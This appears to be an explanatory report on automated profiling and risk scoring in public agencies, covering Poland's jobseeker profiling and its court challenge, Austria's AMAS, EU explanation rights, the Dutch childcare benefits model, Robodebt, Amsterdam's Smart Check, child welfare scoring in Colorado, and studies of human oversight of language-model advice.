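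Jobseekers tried to game the system despite its secrecy, according to GISWatch, which cites a study the foundation published in October 2015, six months before the court ruled. Jobseekers could already guess that "immediately" was a better answer than "unable to say" when a caseworker asked when they could start work. Some caseworkers had learnt from experience which answers produced the profile they wanted.

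It is harder to tell whether gaming increased after the ministry released the points, but there is no sign in the figures of the large-scale manipulation it had warned about. If many people had used the points to escape the third profile, that profile's share of the unemployed should have fallen, but in the figures from 2015 onwards it stayed between 29% and 35%. This is weak evidence, because other changes could have offset a fall. Unemployment was falling, which may have left a larger share of people with poor prospects on the register, and people who wanted only health insurance had a reason to aim for the third profile.

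The ministry's point that only a few people would see the rules is also a reason to publish them, since it could have put them on its own website for everyone to see. Caseworkers who suspected dishonest answers could already override the result, and the handbook gave this as the purpose of overrides. A tool that relies on official records, as AMAS mostly did, also gives jobseekers fewer answers to manipulate.

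### Where a jobseeker could complain

The law gave Polish jobseekers no direct way to appeal against a profile. Fundacja Panoptykon (2016) recommended creating one, along with clearer criteria. The ministry maintained that anyone could ask the office for a new profile, but it did not identify a legal basis for such requests when answering members of parliament. The regulation allowed an office to set a new profile when a jobseeker's situation changed, but did not specify whether the jobseeker could start the process. Some employment offices told the ministry they were unsure about this.

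Practice therefore varied between offices, sometimes widely even between those with similar numbers of jobseekers. The foundation collected data from 35 offices in 2015. Some changed profiles fairly often on the caseworker's initiative, while others almost never did, or did so only after a written request.

The only way left to contest a profile was to wait for a formal decision, such as a refusal of a particular kind of help, and challenge the profile in an appeal against that decision. By June 2018 the Tribunal could find only two published court rulings that dealt with profiling even indirectly, although 300,000 to 400,000 people a year were in the third profile. Both rulings came from the administrative court in Poznań.

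The first concerned a man who said a caseworker had fitted his replies to the software's options and then pressed him to accept the completed questionnaire. He wrote that the answers were "not mine but the employee's" and refused to cooperate further. The office removed his unemployed status. In October 2015 the court upheld the decision, finding that he had persistently refused to answer questions. It relied partly on a printout of the questionnaire and a recording of the interview.

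In the second case, the office refused a woman a grant to continue her education because it had put her in the third profile four months earlier. In September 2016 the court annulled the refusal. It held that profiling must not be automatic or depend on a single standard survey, and that the office had failed to keep her profile up to date. It told the authorities to profile her again, based on her needs and abilities as a whole, and then reconsider the grant.

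The woman could go to court because she had applied and received a formal refusal. Someone who never applies, because a caseworker says people in the third profile can't get the grant, has no refusal to appeal. Protesting earlier also carries a risk, since the man lost his registration before any court had considered his complaint about the answers.

### What the Constitutional Tribunal decided

Poland's Ombudsman challenged the profiling rules before the Constitutional Tribunal in December 2016. The unanimous judgment came on 6 June 2018, and its official English text is Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018). It contains two main rulings:

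1. The law did not have to provide a separate appeal against a profile. In this respect, the provision that required offices to profile people was constitutional.
2. Parliament could not leave the method of profiling, including the scope of the personal data, to a ministerial regulation. The provision that did so was unconstitutional and would lapse twelve months after the judgment's official publication.

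GISWatch's claim that the bill introducing profiling violated the constitution is therefore too broad. Jobseekers lost on the issue of appeal, which was closest to their own complaints.

On that issue, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that a profile was neither a "case", for which the constitution guarantees access to a court, nor a first "decision", for which it guarantees an appeal, because a profile did not finally settle anyone's rights. A profile ruled out some kinds of help, but it gave no enforceable claim to the others, and the constitution gives nobody a right to a particular job programme. Even if a profile counted as a ruling, it would be a preliminary one, which a court could review later along with the final decision. In the tribunal's view, parliament was entitled to prefer a quicker and cheaper procedure.

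The minister had argued that nobody could properly review a profile, because an appeal body would have to assess a conversation that the office had not recorded. The Tribunal rejected this because a jobseeker could appeal to the provincial governor, who could hear witnesses and examine documents, and because the Poznań court had shown that review was possible. The Tribunal accepted that one of the existing routes was delayed and the other had no clear basis in law, but found them sufficient.

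The argument is sound if every exclusion eventually leads to a formal refusal. It is weaker for people who never apply and for anyone whose course starts before their appeal ends.

The second ruling rested on a stricter part of the constitution, Article 51. Under it, only a statute can oblige people to disclose information about themselves, and a statute must set the rules for collecting it. The Polish statute specified who took part in profiling, when it happened and what the result meant, but not what data the office could collect, how a jobseeker could correct the data, or how the software turned the data into points. The minister's regulation listed the factors in outline, and the unpublished questionnaire supplied the rest.

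Parliament may not have known what it was delegating. The bill came with a draft of the regulation, but the ministry replaced it with a very different version before the second reading. The Tribunal found no evidence that members had seen the new text. By the time of the case, the lower house itself, the Prosecutor General and the data protection authority all agreed that the provision was unconstitutional, and only the minister defended it.

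On the same day, the Tribunal sent parliament and the minister a list of faults that it could not rule on for formal reasons. Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018) criticises the lack of rules on how long offices could keep the data and how jobseekers could see, correct or delete them. It warns that jobseekers could be treated arbitrarily and unequally because their right to request a new profile was unclear. It also finds that the law did not specify whether caseworkers could correct the computer's result. That power appeared only in the ministry's own tools and handbook.

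The Tribunal thus considered the procedure constitutional without a separate appeal, but also in urgent need of repair. These views are compatible because a constitution sets only a minimum standard. An agency that cites the judgment as approval of its complaints process would be leaving out the judges' criticism.

### Why legal authority brought the tool down

Profiling ended in 2019. The judgment set a deadline but was probably not the only reason. Ministry officials had been promising changes since at least 2016, and in the ministry's survey of employment offices, almost 45% of respondents said that profiling did not help to target assistance better, while almost 35% found it useful.

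Parliament could have met the Tribunal's objection by moving the list of data and the rules for using them into the statute, without changing how the software scored people. It could still have added seven points for speaking no foreign language. The Ombudsman's application concerned legal powers and procedure, so the Tribunal did not consider whether the score predicted anything or treated women or disabled people fairly.

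It is not surprising that this challenge succeeded while others were never made. A lawyer can show that a statute is too vague by comparing it with the constitution. Showing that a formula is inaccurate requires the records of thousands of jobseekers and what happened to them, and the ministry itself had never compared the two. In an individual appeal, the invented jobseeker could prove that the caseworker had recorded the wrong answer, but she couldn't prove from her own case that the correct answer carried too many points. Only an auditor or regulator with access to the records could prove that.

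A ruling on legal authority helps everyone at once, including people who would never complain. It also forces a public debate if the government wants to keep the tool. However, the twelve-month delay let offices keep using a provision that the Tribunal had already found unconstitutional, and the ruling gave no individual remedy to people whom the tool had misjudged. The argument also failed in Austria, where the Verwaltungsgerichtshof in 2023 rejected the data protection authority's objection that the law authorising AMAS was too general.

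### Austria's plan for disagreement

AMS planned to tell jobseekers more. Advisers would discuss the calculated chances with each jobseeker and record any disagreement in the support agreement, which sets out what the agency and the jobseeker will do. The jobseeker could also complain to the office's ombudsman.

The record is an improvement on Poland's system, where the software logged caseworkers' overrides but had no entry for jobseekers' objections. An ombudsman or a court can examine a written objection months later. The agency can also count objections and see whether they cluster in one office or around one kind of data.

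Recording an objection doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, though. The adviser who made the assessment would also decide whether to change it, and the ombudsman was part of the agency. Since jobseekers had no legal claim to a particular support plan, it is unclear what a court could have ordered if both refused. AMS had also not released all the coefficients, so the scoring method was only partly public.

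AMAS never became compulsory nationwide, so nobody knows how often an objection would have changed a result. An agency that adopts a similar plan could publish each year how many jobseekers objected and how many of them it moved to another group. Some people may stay silent because they don't understand their score or fear annoying their adviser, so a low number of objections wouldn't necessarily mean the scores were right.

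### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The GDPR lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected. A jobseeker can use the copy to check the answers and past spells of unemployment on record. Article 15 also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes an automated decision covered by Article 22.

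The EU's Court of Justice explained what this information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. When she asked the credit agency how it had assessed her, it cited trade secrecy.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that an organisation could explain how different data about the person would have changed the result. If the organisation believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the trade secret against the person's right to an explanation. National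 law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure.

An employment service could easily produce this kind of explanation. AMAS gave one of the invented Austrian men a 49% chance of finding work because he had once been unemployed for 200 days. The service could have told him that his score would have been 68% if that spell had been shorter than 180 days. If it had actually lasted 100 days, he would know which record to challenge. The explanation is less useful to a man who learns that he would have scored higher if he were younger, because he can't change or dispute his age. He might still use it to argue that the agency should give age less weight.

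The ruling concerned business secrets, but its procedure would also suit an agency that worries, as the Polish ministry did, about jobseekers gaming the scoring. A judge could examine the points in private and decide whether releasing them to one person would do harm.

### Which decision does the explanation belong to?

In Austria, people can use this right only if there has been a concrete automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set this condition in the credit-scoring case of June 2026, where it was not enough that a mail-order company might have used the man's score against him.

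His case also shows how slow the process can be. He asked the credit agency for his data in April 2021 and complained to the data protection authority that July. The authority ordered the agency to explain its scoring in January 2022, and a court upheld the order in November 2025. The 2026 judgment annulled that court's ruling, so he still had no final answer more than five years after his request.

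The text gives the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's view some support, since Article 15 refers to the automated decisions in Article 22. Without a limit of this kind, organisations might have to explain every score they calculate, including scores nobody uses. But Article 15 requires the information "at least" in those cases, so it could be read to cover other cases too. A further problem with the narrow reading is that people may need to know how a score was used before they can obtain the information that would tell them.

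Jobseekers would be better placed than the man in this case on one point, because an employment service that scores someone and then assigns them to a group has made an identifiable decision about that person. They would still have to show that the score was decisive and the effect significant. The Federal Administrative Court accepted in 2025 that AMS advisers made the decisions themselves, which took AMAS outside Article 22. On the Austrian reading, jobseekers would then have no right under Article 15 to an explanation of the model's logic. The adviser's independence protects them in another way if it is real, but gives them little in return for the lost explanation if it exists mainly on paper.

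### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap, because it also covers decisions that a human makes using a system's output. It applies to most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A person affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

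The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Assuming that the effect on the jobseeker is significant enough, the two laws combine as follows on the Austrian reading of the GDPR:

| How the agency reached the decision | Explanation under GDPR Article 15 | Explanation under AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive score from a listed AI system | Yes | Only for what the GDPR doesn't cover |
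| Adviser decides, using a listed AI system | No | Yes |
| Decisive score from a points system written by people | Yes | No |
| Adviser decides, using a points system written by people | No | No |

Jobseeker profiling may not be on the list of high-risk uses. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so the proposed postponement of the high-risk rules could also delay it in practice.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. A jobseeker who learns that she lost a place on a course mainly because of a score still has to appeal under national law or find an adviser willing to reconsider. Poland's profiling would probably fall in the third or fourth row of the table, depending on whether a court accepted that caseworkers really made the decisions. If the court did accept this, a jobseeker could obtain her recorded answers under the GDPR, but would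 have to use Polish freedom of information law, as the Panoptykon Foundation did, to find out how they were scored.

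## What happened where agencies used automation for graver decisions?

If a profiling tool misjudges a jobseeker, that person may lose a training place or wait months for an interview. Other agencies have used automation where a mistake can lead to a debt, an accusation of fraud or a visit from an investigator. Three of the four cases below used a predictive score, as Austria's AMAS did. The fourth, Australia's Robodebt, applied one fixed calculation to everyone.

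| Case | Method | What followed from the result | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Predictive score | Staff checked the application | A stopped benefit and a demand to repay it |
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed calculation | A debt, unless the recipient disproved it | Repaying money the person had been entitled to |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Predictive score | Staff investigated a welfare application | A needless investigation |
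| Douglas County, Colorado | Predictive score | Staff took the score into account when deciding whether to investigate a family | A needless investigation, or a child left in danger |

### The Dutch risk model

The Netherlands pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and reclaims any excess later. From 2013 to 2019 Toeslagen, the benefits department of the tax administration, used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check before payment. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes how the model worked.

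Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that they had already found to be correct or incorrect. Each month it scored new and changed applications from 0 to 1, using indicators such as income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. The average score was 0.05. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

The model predicted errors of any kind, including honest ones. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the agency had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. The training examples recorded only whether an application was correct, so the model could not have learned from them to distinguish a confused parent from a dishonest one.

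One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Toeslagen included it partly because a criminal gang had recently claimed benefits in the names of people it brought from Bulgaria, and partly because staff thought foreign applicants made more mistakes. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The authority held that Toeslagen could have used less intrusive data. A foreign applicant's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which none of the indicators measured.

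Toeslagen had already removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018, because it no longer helped to predict errors. Other indicators still led the model to give vulnerable families high scores. When officials examined the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit, they found a disproportionate number of single parents, families with incomes under €20,000 and people without Dutch nationality. The ministry attributed part of this to the benefit rules, which pay the most to people on low incomes, but could not rule out bias.

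Even the regulator had trouble learning what the model used, and a parent whose benefit had been stopped had much less chance of finding out. In July 2017 the tax administration told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen corrected that statement in April 2019.

### Staff who could not see the score

A member of staff decided every case the model selected, without knowing the score or why the model had chosen the application. Hiding the score prevented staff from deferring to it, but it also meant they couldn't notice when the model had selected someone for a bad reason.

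Much of the harm began when staff checked each application against the legal requirements. Toeslagen interpreted the law so strictly that a small error could lead to a very large demand for repayment. If a parent didn't send a document, or the agency failed to properly record one it received, staff could wrongly cut the benefit.

An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined what happened to people after the model selected their applications. The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases.

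The figure depends on the same strict rules, so it may overstate the model's accuracy. Toeslagen also added the results of these checks to the model's training data. A correct prediction could therefore mean only that an official applying those rules would find a fault.

The researchers compared files selected by the model with files that Toeslagen had checked for other reasons. Their comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. For childcare benefit, they used 600 applications that staff had checked because the amount was high:

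| Childcare benefit files | Selected by the model | Selected for a high amount |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who did not fully answer a request for documents | 221 | 197 |
| Those among them who got a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Applicants who objected or asked for a revision | 67 | 81 |
| Those among them who succeeded | 46 | 51 |
| Applicants marked for manual checks of all later changes | 233 | 186 |
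| Later recognised as victims of the scandal | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

(The last row leaves out 100 files in each group that the researchers had chosen because the applicants were recognised victims.)

The study found no sign that staff treated people more harshly after the model selected them, but this doesn't show that the treatment was fair. By law, staff had to send a reminder before stopping a benefit over missing documents, yet in both groups most people who needed a reminder never got one. The study recorded only which steps staff took, not whether their decisions were right. Toeslagen's own employees collected the data, and two outside professors checked the method.

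The values in the last row are almost identical, which is evidence against blaming the scandal mainly on an algorithm. Being checked was dangerous however the agency had chosen the file. The model contributed by sending more of these checks to people on low incomes and, for years, to foreigners.

Toeslagen then labelled some people as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which could bar them from a personal repayment plan. It applied the label in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases that the model had selected, or about 12%. During some periods, a fixed rule applied the label to any parent whose debt was above a certain amount, whatever the parent had intended.

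Appeals corrected few of these decisions. The 93,000 selected applications led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. In the sample, about two thirds of the childcare objections succeeded. But the highest administrative court accepted the strict reading of the law until October 2019, so parents had little hope of challenging the rule itself.

### Dutch compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had assessed almost everyone who applied for recognition as a victim. The average payment was about €40,400 and the total was more than €1.7 billion, according to ministerial answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). About 60% of victims received the minimum of €30,000.

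Those totals imply roughly 42,000 victims. By January 2024, about 5,500 of the people the risk model selected had been recognised as victims. The final number is probably higher, because assessments were still going on, but it would have to almost quadruple to reach half of all victims. Many parents came under suspicion in other ways, including through a team that investigated childcare providers for organised fraud.

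Victims can also claim for further losses, such as lost income or a home they had to sell. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) reports more than 20,000 such claims by June 2026 and forecasts about 26,000. The government aims to settle them by the end of 2027. In September the foundation handling most claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). By mid-October the government was expected to miss its target, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million.

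Poor records have made it hard to decide who deserves compensation. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) covers an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more. The ministry rejects this and says it can tell from its records that it sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. It will not reassess these parents or ask for the money back.

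A generous minimum payment spares victims from proving losses that the agency's own failures made hard to document. But it also goes to some people who may not have been wronged, and NRC's sources say these people's claims delayed help for others.

Authorities took children from some of the affected families into care, a harm that no payment can undo. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government will not re-examine all of these files for now, although it had promised to.

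### Robodebt: a debt from an average

The central step in Robodebt, which commentators often cite as a warning about artificial intelligence, was simple division. Australia ran the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on people's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual income. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

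Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. (These rules are invented and simpler than the real ones.) A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Over the year she earns A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| During the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
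|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to per fortnight | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Total overpayment | A$0 | A$5,525 |

She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of A$5,525. The debt would have been correct if she had secretly earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Her annual income is A$26,000 either way, so the agency can't use it to tell an honest claimant from a dishonest one.

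Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the official inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy that the method in effect assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially unlikely for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the Australian tax year.

An annual total could reasonably prompt an agency to look further, for example by asking the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department instead told recipients about the mismatch and left them to explain it. If they didn't provide the fortnightly figures, it could use the average to calculate a debt. The government would normally have to prove that someone owed it money, but now the recipient had to disprove it. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might need payslips from six years earlier, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed.

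Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the way the scheme used averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Its final report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

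The commission also criticised how officials had made the decisions. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found it remarkable how little interest there seemed to have been in whether the scheme was legal, and how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers (preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

The basic failure was inadequate evidence. Putting a caseworker in charge would not have solved it, because a caseworker who approved each debt without seeing payslips would have approved the same false debts. A more accurate computer system would not have helped either, because the existing one already did the division correctly.

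Individual appeals exposed the problem. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes many tribunal decisions against averaging, and several inquiries by oversight bodies, while the scheme was running. But each tribunal decision settled one person's debt, and the government kept averaging other people's incomes. In Poland, a single constitutional ruling struck down the rule behind everyone's profile.

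In 2020 the government agreed to refund what people had paid towards debts based on averaging. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation to settle a class action.

### Smart Check: a careful model that failed its pilot

The Dutch childcare model had obvious faults, such as the nationality indicator, that a more careful agency could have avoided. Amsterdam tried to avoid such faults in Smart Check, a model its welfare department worked on from 2021. The model would select which applications for social assistance needed further investigation.

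The City of Amsterdam described Smart Check in the public register of government algorithms. The system was trained on past applications and used 15 pieces of data about each new one. An employee then checked the applications it selected. The city tested the model for bias related to characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality, took outside advice, and revised the model when the tests showed a problem.

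The city then tried the revised version on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. This account comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which obtained several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants. The city itself found the system neither fair nor effective enough.

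A model that passes a fairness test on old records can still fail on new applicants because they differ from the old ones, or because a group is so small that its error rate changes a lot by chance. Correcting an imbalance can also shift mistakes from one group to another, as in Achterhold and colleagues' test of AMAS.

In Amsterdam, the evidence from the pilot was the check that worked. The city had announced in the register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better, and it stopped when the results were poor. Smart Check, like AMAS, had an impressive list of safeguards, and a court that saw only the plan would have had little reason to expect poor results.

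Ending the project protected applicants from a biased model, but it didn't make the existing method fair. Amsterdam still has to decide which applications to investigate, and caseworkers may be biased too. An agency that rejects a model should test whatever method it uses instead just as carefully.

### Child welfare: staff who decided first

American child welfare agencies receive reports about more than seven million children a year and must decide which to investigate. An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family, while ignoring a report can leave a child with an abuser. *Better Together?* (2025) notes that in Californian data from 2014 to 2019, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

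Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied how caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, used a predictive tool (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026). The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk that authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Its model used 460 variables from child welfare and benefit records, but not the report that staff were discussing.

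The county randomly assigned teams to work with or without the score. It filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, more than twice as long as the average Polish profiling interview. They read the family's history and the new report and discussed whether to investigate. Teams with access to the score were supposed to look at it only after this discussion and take it into account in their final decision.

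How they reacted depended on the score:

- **Middling scores:** Caseworkers mostly ignored them. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another thought such scores were useless. They had to choose between investigating and not investigating, and a number near the middle didn't point either way.
- **Extreme scores that matched their view:** Caseworkers accepted these as confirmation and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team.
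- **Scores that contradicted their view:** Caseworkers usually kept their decision and explained why the tool might be wrong. They thought it gave too much weight to a family's past or to single factors such as alcohol, and that it missed the context.

Some of this criticism was right. The tool didn't use the current report, so it couldn't take into account that a child had just been injured. But staff also misunderstood the score. Some thought it included the parents' criminal records, which it didn't. The screen showed the probability of removal for each score, but caseworkers discussed only the number out of 20. A score of 20 sounds like near certainty, but it meant a 35% chance of removal.

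Eiermann and colleagues found that a score changed the decision on only two of the 207 reports, though some of the 207 were discussed by teams that couldn't see the score. The two scores were 16 and 20, and in both cases the team had planned not to investigate the allegations and then decided that someone should.

They also found no significant relationship between the score and the decision to investigate, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one. Still, if the tool and the caseworkers had both been good at detecting the same danger, they would probably have agreed more often, even if nobody looked at the score. They may have differed because caseworkers were deciding whether a report needed an investigation now, while the tool was predicting removal over two years.

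Human reviewers in Douglas County therefore did make up their own minds. But Green's warning that people oversee algorithms badly applies even when they don't simply obey them, and caseworkers who find a reason to dismiss every inconvenient score aren't checking it very well either. The study didn't follow the children, so it can't show whether the caseworkers or the tool were right more often. It covers one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

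The order of the meeting probably mattered. Seeing the score last protects a team's independent judgement, but by then the team has an opinion to defend. An agency could ask staff for a reason whenever they keep their first view despite an extreme score, as long as this doesn't make it as hard to disagree with the score as it was in Poland.

The choice to predict removal from home is also open to question. The authorities decide when to remove a child, so a model may partly be predicting how they treat certain families. An earlier study of more than a million investigations in 121 US counties (Eiermann, 2024) found that after adopting such tools, agencies confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children, and more often among poor children and those at high risk. The tools did not make agencies less likely to confirm maltreatment again later.

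The mistake child welfare staff fear most is failing to investigate a report about a child in danger, and appeals do little to correct it. A family can complain about an investigation, but a child is unlikely to challenge a decision not to investigate. To find these mistakes, an agency has to go back to the reports it didn't investigate and see what happened to the children.

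## Which lessons hold for modern AI systems?

The tools in the earlier cases turned data about a person into a number, a group or a debt, whereas language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text. Some language models now work as agents, which carry out a series of steps themselves, such as searching a database and filling in a form. The lessons from profiling about human oversight, the right to contest a decision and the choice of a goal each apply only partly to these newer systems.

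### Language models in employment services

Employment services have mostly introduced language models to inform and advise people. In Britain, the AI company Anthropic is building an assistant for the government website GOV.UK. The assistant will first help people find work and training (HTN's *DSIT partners with Anthropic on AI assistant to help people navigate GOV.UK*, 2026). Jobseekers will be free not to use it (FutureScot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*). France Travail, the successor to Pôle Emploi, is introducing generative AI for counsellors, jobseekers and employers, and Greece's service has a chatbot for the public (OECD's *Improving Public Employment Services through Artificial Intelligence in France and Greece*).

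Other tools help staff. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes an agent that fills in benefit applications, which a caseworker then corrects and approves. Colorado has tested a model that drafts questions about unemployment benefit claims.

None of these accounts describes a language model that sorts jobseekers into groups or decides who gets a training place, so much of the evidence below comes from related fields. Some services use no generative AI. One is New Zealand's new job-matching site, where more than 94,000 benefit recipients had updated their profiles by August 2026, according to New Zealand Government's *Getting Kiwis into work with website upgrade* (2026).

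The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, drew on 31 interviews in eight public administrations and found that civil servants often try out commercial AI tools outside official channels. If caseworkers use a chatbot without their agency's knowledge, the agency can't supervise that use, and a jobseeker's file won't show that the chatbot influenced a decision.

### Reviewing advice that comes with reasons

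Polish caseworkers saw a proposed profile but no reasons for it. A language model can produce reasons for its answer, and these may reveal a mistake, for instance if they cite a health problem that the jobseeker no longer has. But they may also persuade the caseworker to accept a bad answer.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to measure how persuasive AI systems can be, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The most persuasive humans were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did.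 In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinions better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing when they had been misled. Most of the effect wore off within five to ten months, but that would be too late for a caseworker who may have to approve a decision within minutes.

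The participants in these experiments discussed politics or charity with a system instructed to persuade them. A caseworker, by contrast, has a file to check, and an agency can tell its system to set out the arguments on both sides. Even so, the experiments are a reason to keep explanations short and link each reason to an entry in the file, because someone with a five-minute interview can't verify 300 words of claims.

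In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested caseworkers more directly, asking 125 of them from Los Angeles charities to answer 45 difficult questions about eligibility for food assistance. Some answered alone, while others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied the accuracy of the suggestions from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, reached 76%. For 35 of the questions, the researchers could also compare the effects of right and wrong suggestions:

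| Question | Correct answers without a suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to help. If caseworkers score *n* without a suggestion, *c* with a correct one and *w* with a wrong one, the chatbot must be right more often than (*n* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*). That is just over 80% of the time for easy questions and less than 20% for hard ones. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the first figure is particularly uncertain. A chatbot can therefore improve answers on unusual cases while worsening them on cases staff already understand.

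Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its real accuracy. They followed bad advice on questions they could have answered correctly alone. Those with the best chatbots also ignored so much good advice that they scored 20 points lower than if they had always agreed with the chatbot. Telling staff to be more sceptical would lead them to reject more of the bad advice, but also more of the good.

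A trial in Colorado shows how easily an agency could misjudge such a tool. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, had eight officials draft follow-up questions on past unemployment claims, with a language model's help in some weeks and without it in others. All eight found the model useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. Reviewers who didn't know which drafts the model had helped with showed no clear preference for those drafts.

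The same reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the office had originally sent, by 54% to 31%. They also preferred the questions officials wrote unaided during the trial to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. The officials may have been unusually skilled, or may have taken more care because researchers were watching. Without the comparison group, Colorado would have credited the model with an improvement that happened anyway. The model was small, because claimants' data had to stay on the agency's own system, and it is now old, so a current one might do better.

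### The supervisor's four conditions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), adopts four conditions from earlier research that human oversight has to meet to be effective:

1. The system gives the person a way to intervene and override it.
2. The person has the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions.
3. The person has agency, meaning that they can really override a decision when appropriate.
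4. The person has "fitting intentions", such as wanting decisions to be fair and to respect people's rights.

Poland met the first condition on paper and failed the second. It often failed the third too, because some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides, according to the EDPS. The fourth condition goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which mainly concerns what overseers are able to do. The EDPS supports it with an experiment involving 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

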